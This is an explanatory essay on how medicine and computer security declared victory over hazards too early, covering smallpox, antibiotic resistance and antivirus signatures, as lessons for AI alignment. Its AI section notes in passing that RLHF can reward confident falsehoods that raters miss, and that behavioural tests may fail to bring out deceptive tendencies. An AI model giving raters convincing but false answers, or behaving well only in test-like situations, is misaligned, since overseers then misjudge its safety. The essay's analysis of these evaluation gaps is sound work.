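# How safety fields declared victory too early and what it implies for AI alignment techniques

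## What it means to declare victory too early

People who work on safety sometimes find a measure that works, assume it is enough and turn to other things, and then the danger comes back. Doctors, malaria programmes and spacecraft managers have all made this mistake. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could make it too. They have training methods that visibly improve how their models behave, but researchers disagree about how close those methods come to solving the alignment problem.

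A hazard is something that causes harm, such as a germ, a car crash, a computer virus or a misbehaving AI model. A countermeasure is anything people do to reduce that harm. Premature victory means treating a countermeasure as sufficient and withdrawing effort when the evidence available at the time did not support doing so.

### Four conditions

The definition has four parts, and a case has to meet all of them:

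1. The countermeasure lowers the harm that people measure.
2. People treat the countermeasure as sufficient.
3. They withdraw effort or attention from the hazard.
4. Evidence available at the time did not support this.

A declaration of victory counts as premature here only if the remedy really improved the numbers. That improvement is why stopping looks reasonable to the people who stop.

Several other situations resemble declaring victory too early but are different. A health ministry might search hard for a disease, find none, close its programme, and then see the disease return from a source nobody could have known about. The ministry was wrong, but it made an honest error, because its evidence supported closing the programme. A researcher might tell a newspaper that malaria will be gone in ten years and keep working on it. The forecast may be foolish, but the researcher has not withdrawn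 any effort. Finally, a health service that has already cut deaths from infection to a very low level might put its next dollar into lung cancer. This withdraws some effort from infections, but as long as the service keeps watching for them, it has shifted its priorities, perhaps sensibly, without treating infections as finished.

The condition about evidence needs the most care, because warnings look obvious once a disease has come back. The fair test is what people knew, or could have found out by looking, on the day they stopped. The outcome does not show whether the evidence was good enough, since someone can stop on poor evidence and be lucky. Even evidence that contains no warning can fail to support a decision to stop, if nobody had looked in a way that would have found one.

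### The Surgeon General and the closed book

The most famous example of premature victory in medicine fails this test. For decades, writers have quoted William H. Stewart, Surgeon General of the United States from 1965 to 1969, as saying that it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases" and to call the war on pestilence won. The line appeared in an obituary of Stewart in a leading medical journal and in press coverage of the 2009 influenza outbreak. *Infectious disease emergence and global change*, a 2012 paper, gives it as fact and dates it to 1969.

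Brad Spellberg, an infectious-disease physician in Los Angeles, had repeated the line himself. In *Dr. William H. Stewart: Mistaken or Maligned?*, Spellberg (2008) reported that he had spent five years looking for its source and found only secondary citations, many of which cited one another. The Office of the Public Health Service Historian had also failed to find a primary source, according to its *FAQs*. Its staff had asked Stewart, who could not recall whether he had said it.

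Spellberg then worked with Bonnie Taylor-Blake of the University of North Carolina to trace the remark. For *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* (Spellberg and Taylor-Blake, 2013), they searched newspaper archives, book and journal databases, the medical literature and congressional records, including Stewart's own testimony, and found no source. The only book to cite a primary source cites an address that Stewart gave to state health officers in 1967, but in the surviving text he said that "warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field". In September 1968, at the dedication of a building at Johns Hopkins University, he did argue that microbiology could no longer serve as the measure of public health and that the field had to turn to illnesses with many causes. In the same passage, he said of the older work that "maintenance of a vigilant effort will always be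 required".

The legend seems to have grown from that speech. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake found no trace of it in print before May 1989, when the US government's institute for infectious diseases held a conference on emerging viruses. Stewart did not attend. Someone at the meeting cited a 1969 speech of his as an example of complacency, and the New York Times reported it. The same month, Newsday put the words in quotation marks and reported that Stewart had said them to Congress. In a later footnote, one of the conference organisers gave the source as a personal communication from someone who had only heard about the speech from others. Business Week repeated the story in 1991. In 1994 the Newsday writer told it again in a best-selling book, which gave the date as 1967 and the audience as a gathering of state health officers, and left out the quotation marks.

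Spellberg and Taylor-Blake conclude flatly that Stewart never made the remark. The Office of the Public Health Service Historian, whose answer mentions only the 1967 speech, says it can neither confirm the remark nor rule it out. The Office's caution is right, because no search of this kind can rule out a remark that nobody wrote down. But two surviving speeches from the relevant years are better evidence of what Stewart believed than a chain of hearsay that starts two decades later.

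Stewart's service did shift its effort, though. A 1968 government report with his name on the title page recorded declining interest in infectious diseases and growing concern with chronic ones, but noted that major tasks remained in controlling infection. In 1971 he explained the reasoning to the New York Times. The American death rate had fallen steadily from 1900 to about 1950 and then levelled off. Medicine had reduced infections so far and so fast that there was little room for further gains, and chronic disease and accidents now caused most deaths. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake call the shift rational and say it would have been irresponsible not to make it. That seems right, since Stewart moved resources because of mortality figures and kept saying that infectious disease needed watching.

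Others are harder to defend. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake point to published statements from 1948 to the mid-1980s, by a Nobel laureate and a medical dean among others, that infectious disease was virtually conquered. The examples vary in strength. Robert Petersdorf, a leader in the specialty, wrote in 1978 that he could see no need for 309 more trainees unless they spent their time "culturing each other", but he was joking about staffing more than claiming that infections were over. A Harvard epidemiologist was blunter and said that infectious diseases belonged in the history books, if David J. Weber remembers him correctly in *ASHE careers* (2025). There is some evidence that funding reflected this optimism. The Business Week article reported that the budget of the National Institutes of Health more than doubled between 1970 and 1975 while its funding for infectious-disease research grew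 by 20%, which would mean that the field's share fell by over two-fifths. But the same article repeated the Stewart legend, and by its figures the field still received more money than before. Whether the evidence at the time contradicted the optimists depends largely on what doctors then knew about germs that survive antibiotics.

It matters whether Stewart said the words. Taylor-Blake (2013) recalled in *On a medical misattribution* that journal reviewers had asked more than once what difference it made. Two days later, Taylor-Blake related that a journalist who had helped to spread the line felt similarly, and thought the larger point was that American doctors around 1970 commonly thought this way. But if Stewart is guilty of declaring victory too early even without the words, so is anyone who moves money from a shrinking problem to a growing one, and the charge would fit almost every budget.

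### Smallpox, where the evidence was good enough

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last case of endemic smallpox appeared in Somalia in October 1977, but health officials still had to show that the disease was gone. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared it eradicated, and countries then stopped vaccinating. The harm had fallen, people judged the campaign sufficient, and they withdrew most of the effort behind it. A premature declaration of victory follows the same steps and differs only in the quality of the evidence.

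*The Certification of Eradication* describes how officials gathered that evidence. It is a chapter of the campaign history that Frank Fenner and colleagues wrote for WHO in 1988. Fenner had chaired the commission that gave the final verdict, so this is an insider's account, though he and his colleagues admit several blunders.

In 1967, a WHO scientific group set the criteria for smallpox eradication, and an expert committee confirmed them in 1971, while the disease was still spreading in Asia and Africa. They required at least two years of active surveillance after the last known case before anyone could conclude that transmission had probably stopped. The committee argued that a reasonably good surveillance system finds any leftover pocket of disease within 12 months. Fenner and colleagues concede that the two-year figure was arbitrary, but it turned out to be generous. In Brazil, Indonesia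 and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks after they thought transmission had ended, but never more than 34 weeks after. After the success in India, WHO's smallpox staff came to believe that one year would be enough where surveillance had stayed active, but they kept the two-year requirement.

Two years without a reported case of smallpox mean little if nobody is searching for it. In 1971 neither WHO nor the Indian government knew of serious outbreaks in a refugee camp in West Bengal until an American epidemiologist spotted smallpox cases in television news film of the camp. In the last countries to eliminate smallpox, among them India, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Somalia, searchers therefore went house to house across the whole country several times, finishing each round in three or four weeks. Separate assessors then revisited a random sample of the same places to check the searchers' work.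 WHO offered a reward, eventually US$1,000, for a confirmed case. Nobody ever collected it, but supervisors also used it to check how well the search teams had done, by asking villagers whether they had heard of the reward. Laboratories tested more than 4,000 specimens a year in 1978 and 1979, and no specimen after October 1977 contained the virus.

The neatest check used facial scars. About 70% of survivors of the severe Asian form of smallpox kept pockmarks. Survey teams examined children up to age 15. The older ones had lived through the last years of the disease, so some should have had marks, and a team that found none had probably not looked properly. A marked child born after the last known case would have meant that the authorities had missed an outbreak.

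*Smallpox*, a 2021 review, reports that in India in 1977 national teams found no pockmarks on about 272,000 preschool children and found them on 38 of about 224,000 schoolchildren. A visiting international commission found them on 18 of some 27,000 schoolchildren, a rate four times as high. Commissions deliberately went to high-risk areas, and *The Certification of Eradication* attributes such gaps to this. Across 39 African and Asian countries, investigators dated the illness behind each scar and found no child who had fallen ill after the last reported case. Pockmark surveys were of little use against variola minor, the mild form of smallpox, which left clear scars on only 7% of patients in Somalia. Teams there tracked chickenpox instead, reasoning that a system able to detect most chickenpox would detect smallpox too.

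WHO also had commissions of outside experts judge its work. They read each country's report, chose which villages and clinics to visit, and then either accepted the claim or listed what they still needed. The first commission, in South America in 1973, reviewed the records superficially. Several members had worked in the campaign, and a Brazilian health official chaired it at the Brazilian government's insistence. Its conclusion was correct, but under the four conditions that would not have justified stopping vaccination on the basis of such an inspection. The commission in fact told countries to keep vaccinating. For Indonesia the following year, WHO asked the governments of Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because a mistake could harm those countries. Both nominees arrived doubtful, and one was convinced that cases were occurring in the slums of Jakarta. The smallpox staff welcomed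 this because a doubter's signature would persuade more people. In total, 76 experts from 48 countries served on the commissions. Commissions certified 63 of the 79 countries that needed special scrutiny, WHO used other kinds of review for the remaining 16, and a Global Commission signed the final verdict in December 1979.

The Global Commission also set out which precautions to keep. *Post-Eradication Operations*, a later chapter of the same history, covers the Commission's 19 recommendations. The first was to end routine vaccination, because the vaccine had serious and occasionally fatal complications. The Commission also recommended a reserve of vaccine for 200 million people, a register of rumoured cases, and tight limits on the laboratories that held the virus. The laboratory limits mattered because there had been another outbreak at a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978, after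 natural transmission had ended. WHO logged 131 rumours between 1980 and 1986, all false alarms. The number of laboratories with stocks of the virus fell from 75 in 1975 to two by 1984. The vaccine depot in New Delhi could not hold its temperature and flooded in heavy rain, so WHO moved the stock to Switzerland. In 1986 an advisory committee decided that the world no longer needed the reserve, but WHO still manages an emergency stockpile and arranges inspections of the two laboratories.

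Ending smallpox vaccination still removed some protection against monkeypox, a related virus. *Emergence of Monkeypox as the Most Important Orthopoxvirus Infection in Humans* cites a survey that found monkeypox incidence in 2005–2007 was twenty times that of 1981–1986. The paper lists the end of vaccination as one of four possible explanations and warns that much of the case data is incomplete. The Global Commission knew about monkeypox in 1979. It asked for continued surveillance but advised against vaccinating the public, even where cases had occurred, because of the vaccine's dangers. That judgement may look worse now, but it concerned a different hazard, which the commission had identified and weighed. Smallpox itself has not returned.

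The biology of smallpox made this easier. The virus had no animal host and did not lie dormant in the body, and silent infections were rare and did not spread, so when nobody was ill, nobody was carrying it. Fenner and colleagues note that the same criterion would be impossible to use for plague or tuberculosis.

### The AI terms

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write essays or code. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the output improves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so nobody can learn what it will do in a new situation by reading the program. An agent is a language model with a task and tools that let it run code, send messages and change files over many steps, often without a person approving each one. It may therefore do damage before anyone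 checks its work, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

An alignment method is a training technique meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. The misbehaving model is the hazard and the alignment method is a countermeasure, to use the same terms as for germs and cars.

One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the predictor. This trains the language model to give answers that raters approve of, which are usually close to what people want, but it can also reward a confident falsehood that a rater fails to catch.

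Another approach is to train the model on written principles. Developers describe how the model should behave, sometimes with their reasons. The model may then use the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, a second model may grade answers against them, or the developers may add texts about them to the training material. If the developer publishes the principles, outsiders can read them, but they cannot tell from the document whether the model has adopted them.

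Developers mostly rely on behavioural tests to judge whether an alignment method is sufficient. Testers put a model in a situation, such as one where it could reach its goal by deceiving someone, and record what it does, usually over many runs. These tests serve the same purpose as house-to-house searches for smallpox, but the searchers knew what a case looked like and knew that a person without symptoms was almost certainly not spreading the disease. A tester who sees no bad behaviour has to work out whether the model lacks the tendency or the test situations failed to bring it out. When the rate of bad behaviour in tests falls, the measured harm has gone down, and the alignment method deserves credit for that reduction. Showing that the method is sufficient requires further evidence about situations that nobody used in training or in designing the tests.

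## Antibiotics: when the hazard adapts to the countermeasure

An antibiotic is a drug that kills bacteria or stops them from multiplying. The smallpox virus never evolved a way around its vaccine, but bacteria have evolved resistance to nearly every antibiotic in wide use. Resistance is an inherited ability to survive a drug. Doctors had seen it before most patients had ever taken penicillin, so anyone who later called bacterial infection a solved problem could have found contrary evidence in the medical journals.

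### How a rare type takes over

In a large population of bacteria, a few cells are often resistant to a drug before being exposed to it, because of a chance error in copying their genes or because they took up a gene from another cell. When the drug arrives, the sensitive cells die or stop dividing, while the resistant ones keep dividing and pass the trait to their descendants. Soon most of the population is resistant, even though no individual cell has adapted to the drug.

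A short formula gives the speed. Let p be the share of cells that are resistant. Then p/(1−p) is the odds, meaning the number of resistant cells for each sensitive one. Let w be the relative fitness of the resistant type: the number of surviving offspring that a resistant cell leaves in one generation, divided by the number that a sensitive cell leaves. Each generation multiplies the odds by w, whatever happens to the total number of cells. Starting from a share p₀, after n generations:

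odds = p₀/(1−p₀) × wⁿ

Suppose one cell in a million is resistant and, under the drug, leaves twice as many offspring as a sensitive cell. After 10 generations the resistant share is about 0.1%, and a laboratory that tested 100 cells would probably find nothing. The share reaches 3% after 15 generations, just over half after 20 (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million), and 97% after 25.

The same formula applies when doctors stop using the drug. Resistance often makes a cell reproduce less, so without the drug w may fall below 1. If resistant cells then leave 5% fewer offspring than sensitive ones, their share takes about 54 generations to drop from 80% to 20%. Their share rose from 20% to 80% in four generations under the drug, when they had a twofold advantage. If resistance does not reduce reproduction, their share does not fall.

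The formula understates the problem because it assumes that cells get their genes only from their parents. Bacteria also pass genes to their neighbours, sometimes to other species, on small loops of DNA called plasmids. One plasmid can carry resistance to several drugs.

### Penicillin

Resistance was already familiar from the sulfonamides, synthetic drugs introduced in the 1930s. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) recounts that doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital saw gonorrhoea resist them in 1937. By 1944 treatment was failing in more than 30% of cases. In 1940, three years before penicillin became available as a medicine in the United States, the biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain found a strain of bacteria that made penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys the drug. In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon of Boston University reported resistant strains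 of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of boils and infected wounds, in hospital patients. They also bred resistance in the laboratory by growing successive generations in weak penicillin.

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave the best-known warning about resistance. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), he imagined a Mr X who buys the drug for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving streptococci become resistant, his wife catches them and develops pneumonia, penicillin fails, and she dies. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough." According to *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*, he had already warned newspaper readers that June and said he hoped people could avert the evil.

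Fleming's advice to use enough penicillin works against bacteria that become tolerant in small steps, because a large enough dose kills those that are only partly tolerant. It is much less effective against bacteria that already make penicillinase, which were the ones that became dominant in hospital wards.

Orsini and colleagues report that Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, found very few resistant staphylococci before 1944. The resistant share rose from 12.5% to 38% between April 1946 and June 1947, and she put it at 59% in 1948. The first rise was a fourfold increase in the odds over 14 months, from one resistant strain for every seven sensitive ones to about six for every ten. That is far slower than in the worked example, but strains in a hospital have to spread from person to person, and many carriers are not taking the drug.

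Barber saw that a small minority of penicillinase-producing cells had multiplied. The following year, at St Thomas' Hospital, she found that nurses who started work on the wards soon carried resistant strains in their noses. She wrote in 1948 that indiscriminate use of penicillin was "seriously menacing its future reputation".

Later counts fitted her explanation, with resistance most common where doctors used the most penicillin. In *Hospital Cross-Infection*, an address to doctors in Bristol, Gillespie (1958) put the share of resistant strains among inpatients and nurses there at over 80%. He added that nurses filling syringes released traces of penicillin into the ward air, which might favour resistant strains even in patients who had never had an injection. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Barking* recorded that in 1959, 82% of 213 strains from hospital inpatients resisted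 penicillin, against 47% of 68 strains from people who attended clinics or family doctors.

Penicillin cut the death rate from staphylococcal bloodstream infections from about 70% to about 25%, but by the mid-1950s the rate was back up to 45%. The drug was still saving lives compared with no treatment, though resistance had undone almost half of the improvement. These are the best figures to hand, but they are second-hand, from the background section of a paper about milk, *Molecular detection of methicillin heat-resistant Staphylococcus aureus strains in pasteurized camel milk*.

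### Methicillin

In his 1958 address, Gillespie said that if only chemists could alter the penicillin molecule so that penicillinase could not break it down, "the staphylococcal problem would be solved". Chemists did this within about a year, and their drug, methicillin, reached British hospitals in 1959.

The national staphylococcal laboratory in north London watched for methicillin resistance from the start, and screened more than 5,000 strains between October 1959 and November 1960. In October 1960 it found three resistant strains, all from a single hospital that had used the drug only once. None of the people who carried them had received it. Within two years doctors elsewhere in Europe were also finding resistant strains, and in Denmark these strains were causing serious infections.

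The explanation came more than half a century later. In *Methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus emerged long before the introduction of methicillin*, Harkins, Pichon and colleagues (2017) read the DNA of 209 early samples, most of which the laboratory had kept freeze-dried. Bacterial DNA changes at a roughly steady rate, so the differences between samples show how long ago their lines split. Their common ancestor lived in about 1946 (plausible range 1938 to 1952). These bacteria survived by carrying a gene for a substitute wall-building protein to which penicillin and methicillin both bind poorly, not by destroying the drug. Harkins and colleagues conclude that years of penicillin use had selected for the gene before methicillin existed.

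Nobody could have read those genomes in 1959, and an ordinary check would probably have missed the strain. At a rate of three strains in 5,000, a test of 500 strains chosen at random before the launch would have found none about three times in four. Doctors knew by then that staphylococci had overcome earlier drugs, and a laboratory experiment soon gave them a specific reason for concern. Barber (1961), in *Methicillin-resistant staphylococci*, grew 18 strains on plates of methicillin for 40 to 50 rounds. All 18 became more resistant, eight of them to a high concentration. None did so by breaking the drug down, the way of surviving penicillin that methicillin had blocked.

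### What people withdrew

Macfarlane Burnet, an Australian immunologist who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote in 1953 that the new drugs would bring the "virtual elimination of infectious disease as a significant factor in social life". Condrau and Kirk (2011), in *Negotiating hospital infections*, quote the line as typical of the period's enthusiasm. By 1953, Barber had been publishing her counts for several years. Burnet had evidence too, since deaths from many infections had fallen sharply and streptococci, once the most dangerous bacteria in surgical wards, were still sensitive to penicillin.

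In 1972 he forecast that the future of infectious disease would be "very dull". People usually quote only those words, but *Emerging infectious diseases* includes the conditions he set first, which asked readers to share a basic optimism and assume that no major catastrophe would occur. Those conditions weaken the claim, but a forecast that leaves out catastrophes is not much use for deciding how many epidemiologists to keep.

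Robert Petersdorf's joke about 309 surplus trainees was closer to an actual decision, because a remark like that could influence how many doctors the specialty trained. *The Doctors' Dilemma....And Oh How (Embarrasingly) Wrong He Got It!* (2018), a blog post, traces it to his 1978 address to a medical honour society in Chicago. The joke does not show that training places fell.

The evidence about laboratories is firmer. *Giants on Clay Feet* (Kirchhelle, 2022) compared the public health laboratories of Britain, the United States and West Germany, which test samples from the population and detect when a disease or a resistant strain is spreading. A 1969 review called for the British service to close 13 of its 63 laboratories over ten years. A reorganisation in 1974 then abolished the local medical officers who had worked with them, and by later estimates about 400 skilled public health doctors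 retired early or dispersed. In the United States, budgeted posts in state and territorial public health laboratories fell 15%, from 6,598 in 1975 to 5,603 in 1982. In 1982, when AIDS had just appeared, the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, considered laying off between 350 and 780 of its 3,700 staff, about half of them in infectious disease.

Complacency explains only some of this. Kirchhelle also blames inflation, a political preference for lean government, and the hope that computers and a strong central office could replace local staff. American laboratories tested a growing number of samples through the 1960s and 1970s, mostly because of work on chronic disease and pollution. But when budgets tightened, officials found work on infectious disease easier to cut than they would have in 1940. The CDC later described American health policy as "complacent rather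 than anticipatory and vigilant".

Drug companies withdrew as well. In the 1980s more than 100 antibiotics were on the market. A microbiologist at the drug company Schering-Plough recalled in Time that the industry had mostly been working on existing classes of drug. According to the same article, US government funding for antibiotic research was declining and many firms were turning to cancer and viruses. Some years later, *Trends in antimicrobial drug development* counted only six new antibacterials among the 506 drugs that the largest companies had disclosed in their development programmes. By 2009 just five major firms were still looking for antibiotics, according to a report from American infectious-disease specialists cited in Harvard Magazine's *Encouraging Antibiotic Innovation*. The number of usable antibiotics in the United States peaked at 113 in 2000 and then fell to 96, according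 to Vice's *The Antibiotic Arms Race Has Another Problem*.

Companies could stop developing antibiotics without believing that infections were over. An antibiotic costs as much to develop as other drugs, but a patient takes it for only a week or two, while a patient with a chronic condition may take a drug for decades. A new antibiotic also has to compete with cheap older ones that still work for most people. Regulators added to the cost. *The United States Food and Drug Administration and the End of Antibiotics*, a letter to a medical journal, complained that companies now had to show that a new drug's cure rate was no more than 10 percentage points below that of an existing one. The number of patients needed for such a trial is inversely proportional to the square of this margin, so a 10-point margin requires about 2.25 times as many patients as a 15-point margin.

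These were sound business reasons, and they weaken the charge that the industry declared victory. They also show how effort can decline even when nobody declares victory. The letter described the public as largely satisfied with the available drugs, "except for the problem of resistance". As long as most buyers were content, a company earned little by preparing for the drugs to fail.

### Whether a supply of new drugs was answer enough

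Defenders of the mid-century doctors can argue that they foresaw resistance and reasonably planned to keep finding new drugs. In the same lecture as his warning, Fleming predicted that chemists would produce better derivatives of penicillin and noted that other scientists had already found streptomycin. Condrau and Kirk show that doubts about antibiotics existed from the beginning. Many clinicians hoped to eradicate bacteria, but the biologist Julian Huxley called eradication an "ecological absurdity", and hospital microbiologists, who thought in ecological terms, expected that killing off one species would make room for another.

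For a while the plan worked. After methicillin and similar drugs arrived, the death rate from staphylococcal blood infections fell back to about 25%, according to the camel milk paper. *Emergence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospitals, 1935-1975* (Finland, 1979), a survey by one of the leading researchers on the subject, reported that staphylococci resistant to many drugs had become less common after 1960. In 1965, doctors had 20 years of experience to suggest that the next drug would arrive before the last one failed.

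That is a good defence of doctors in the 1950s and 1960s, but a weaker defence of later decisions, because a plan that depends on a steady supply of new drugs has to include monitoring it. Anyone could count new approvals and company programmes, and both were falling while resistance grew. There was also an early sign that one new drug at a time might not be enough. From 1957 Japanese doctors found more and more dysentery bacteria that resisted several drugs at once, and by the early 1960s researchers there had worked out that bacteria were passing the resistance to one another. At a World Health Organization meeting on resistance in 1959, the participants could not agree on a definition of the word, and the organisation did not take on international surveillance. Orsini and colleagues suggest that too much faith in researchers and drug companies was partly to blame.

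### Stewardship as a second countermeasure

If using a drug spreads resistance to it, doctors can slow the spread by using it less. Antibiotic stewardship restricts use through rules about who may prescribe which drug and for how long. In the formula, this lowers the advantage of resistant bacteria.

Barber ran one of the first large trials at Hammersmith. By late 1957, 88% of the *S. aureus* cultures there resisted penicillin, and 70% resisted both penicillin and tetracycline. Time's *Cooling the Hot Staph* reports that on seven wards her team banned eight popular antibiotics unless a doctor could show that one of them was clearly the best choice. The doctor then had to give it with a second drug. Pairing helps because if one cell in a million resists each drug, and the two resistances arise independently, only one in a million million resists both. A plasmid that carries both resistances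 removes this advantage. On some wards doctors could not use penicillin at all. Elsewhere staff had to inject it in a side ward, from a sealed cartridge that kept it out of the air.

Restricting the drugs mostly changed which staphylococci infected people. After little more than a year, far more of the staphylococci were sensitive to penicillin and tetracycline, and the infections were milder but only slightly less common. There were 452 infections among 5,239 patients over the study.

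Other measures did more to prevent infection itself. Gillespie thought it was an oversimplification to expect more sensible prescribing to solve the hospital problem, and his results support him. In Bristol, 74% of men who had prostate surgery developed urinary infections. A sealed drainage system cut the rate to 57%, and a better disinfectant for the surgical instruments then cut it to 22%. Each group included only a few dozen operations, but the fall is too large to attribute to chance.

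Modern reviews find a similar division. A 2017 review by Peter Davey and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, covered 221 studies of attempts to improve prescribing in hospitals, 58 of them randomised trials. In the trials, the share of patients whose treatment followed the hospital's policy rose from 43% to 58%. Courses of treatment became about two days shorter, and the death rate was 11% with or without the programme. This is strong evidence that hospitals can cut antibiotic use without harming patients, but much weaker evidence about the effect on resistance.

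The main source on whether antibiotic stewardship programmes reduce resistance is a 2017 meta-analysis by David Baur and colleagues, which pooled 32 studies covering nine million patient-days. The programmes were associated with 51% fewer infections and colonisations by Gram-negative bacteria (a broad group that includes *E. coli*) resistant to several drugs, and 37% fewer by methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*. The effect was greater where hospitals also improved hand hygiene. The meta-analysis found no effect on some other resistant bacteria, including enterococci resistant to vancomycin, a drug of last resort. The evidence is limited because most of the studies compared a hospital before and after its programme began, and other things may have changed at the same time.

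A hospital that took such results as sufficient would be repeating the mistake in a new form. Stewardship slows selection, but it does not remove resistance genes that are already common, and these may stay common for years if resistance does the bacteria little harm. One hospital's rules also cannot stop patients from bringing in resistant strains from elsewhere. Keeping a new drug in reserve does not always protect it either. Gillespie sensibly held back two newer antibiotics for dangerous infections, but even the most careful use of methicillin could not have undone the selection that penicillin had already caused. Stewardship also supplies no new drugs, and it makes them less attractive to develop because a company earns little from a product that doctors try not to use.

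Resistance is still increasing. The World Health Organization estimated in its 2025 surveillance report that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotic treatment, and found that resistance had risen since 2018 in over 40% of the combinations of germ and drug it tracks. Orsini and colleagues estimate that resistance kills more than a million people a year. They cite a forecast that resistant infections will play some part in 8.22 million deaths in 2050, including 1.91 million that would not have occurred if the infections had been treatable. They also say in their abstract that resistance could become the leading cause of death by then, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.91 million figure. Since 2017 regulators have approved 13 new antibiotics against the most worrying bacteria, and doctors have already encountered strains that are less sensitive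 to some of them.

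## Antivirus signatures and image classifiers: when a defence covers only known attacks

Unlike bacteria, which become resistant through chance and selection, people who write malicious software can buy the defence, study it and design around it. Antivirus companies have faced such opponents since the late 1980s. From about 2015, researchers faced a similar problem in the laboratory when they tried to protect image-recognition programs from deliberately altered pictures. In both fields, a defence could stop almost every attack its designers knew about and still fail against a new one.

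### From a captured sample to a signature

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Malware is any malicious software, including programs that steal passwords but do not copy themselves.

The first viruses made exact copies of themselves, so they were easy to recognise. Nachenberg (1997), who worked at Symantec, one of the largest antivirus companies, described the method in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*. A researcher who received a new virus looked for a signature, a sequence of instructions that appeared in every copy of the virus and in no other program. The company added the signature to a list and sent the updated list to customers, whose scanners searched program files for every signature on it.

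Searching whole files was slow on the computers of the time, so antivirus companies took a shortcut. Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, and almost all were small, so a scanner could read less than eight kilobytes of each program and still catch the vast majority of viruses. The shortcut relied on virus writers' habits, which they could change.

An antivirus company cannot write a signature for a malicious program until it has a sample of that program or a close relative. NCC Group's *The Demise in Effectiveness of Signature and Heuristic Based Antivirus* (2013), a paper from a security consultancy, lists the steps: somebody has to capture the sample, analyse it and write the signature, and customers then have to install the update. A company can speed up the analysis and delivery, but somebody still has to encounter the program first. Companies may also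 overlook samples they have already captured, as F-Secure and others did for more than 18 months with Flame, a spying program allegedly built for a government.

This delay matters more the faster the malware spreads. If the number of infected machines doubles every month, a two-week delay lets it grow by about 40%. If it doubles every hour, a one-day delay lets it grow nearly 17-million-fold, unless the malware runs out of vulnerable machines first.

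In the mid-1990s most computer viruses spread slowly. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) reported in *Computer Viruses* on several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies, that their IBM laboratory had monitored for six years. Three or four new viruses appeared each day worldwide, but fewer than 10% of the known ones had turned up in a real incident among those PCs. Even a successful virus took months or years to become widespread, so an update that arrived a few weeks late could still protect most customers.

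White and colleagues explained the pattern with an epidemic model. A virus can spread widely only if infected machines pass it on faster than people find and clean them. Antivirus software speeds up the cleaning. They found that it could be remarkably effective within one organisation, but they did not credit it with the big changes worldwide. The Brain virus, for instance, spread when people started their computers from floppy disks and became rare once computers started from hard disks instead.

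They also thought predictions of disaster had a poor record. News reports had warned that the Michelangelo virus, due to erase data on 6 March 1992, would hit up to millions of computers. It destroyed data on very few. But Kephart, a member of the same team, expected viruses to become a bigger problem. His *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* called them "a relatively manageable nuisance" but warned that people were writing them faster and that closer connections between computers would help them spread.

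### Why no program can detect every virus

By then there was already a proof that antivirus software would never be complete. Fred Cohen, who introduced the term "computer virus", gave the argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984). It works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always answers correctly whether that program is a virus.
2. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the answer is "virus", the program does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it spreads.
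3. Either way the answer is wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

The argument rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but not a very good one. Cohen pointed out that some detector can catch any given virus, but that every detector has some virus that can get past it. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) describes Cohen's result alongside a later one, that some viruses are undetectable.

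Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, adds that proofs like Cohen's assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, it is possible in principle to determine whether a program is a virus, but doing so could take an astronomical number of steps. Evans concludes that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice. That seems right, since Cohen's proof doesn't show how often a scanner will fail, but does mean that no company could reasonably expect to build a perfect one.

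Cohen had trouble getting support to look for countermeasures. He said the US National Science Foundation turned down his request for funding in 1987 because the subject "wasn't of current interest" (Lemos, 2003, *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure*).

### Programs that change with every copy

Virus writers soon stopped distributing identical copies. As Nachenberg recounts, they began to encrypt the body of the virus differently in each copy, which left only a short decryption routine unchanged. Antivirus companies took their signatures from that routine instead, but these shorter signatures were more likely to match a harmless program by accident. Polymorphic viruses then generated a new routine for every copy, so no part stayed constant. Some could produce so many versions that a list of fixed patterns was useless against them.

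Antivirus companies responded by running each suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it could do no damage, and waiting for it to unscramble itself. The scanner then looked for a signature in the exposed code. This let researchers add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. However, each simulation had to stop at some point. Nachenberg estimated that simulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all of these viruses, but that would have made the product too slow for the average user.

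Companies also added heuristics, rules of thumb that flag a file if it resembles known malware or behaves suspiciously. Heuristics can catch new malware, but they also raise false alarms. NCC Group cites a false alarm in 2007 that disabled thousands of computers, and another in 2012 in which an antivirus product flagged itself. Making the rules less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more malware through.

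By 2014 criminals were selling evasion as a service. Krebs on Security (2014), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, described services that test a customer's malware against antivirus products and keep disguising it, in some cases automatically, until none of them detects it. According to Krebs, these services were the main reason antivirus software often missed a malicious email attachment in the first 12 to 24 hours after it was sent. A day's delay had hardly mattered in the 1990s, but by 2014 most of an attack could be over in that time.

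### "Antivirus is dead"

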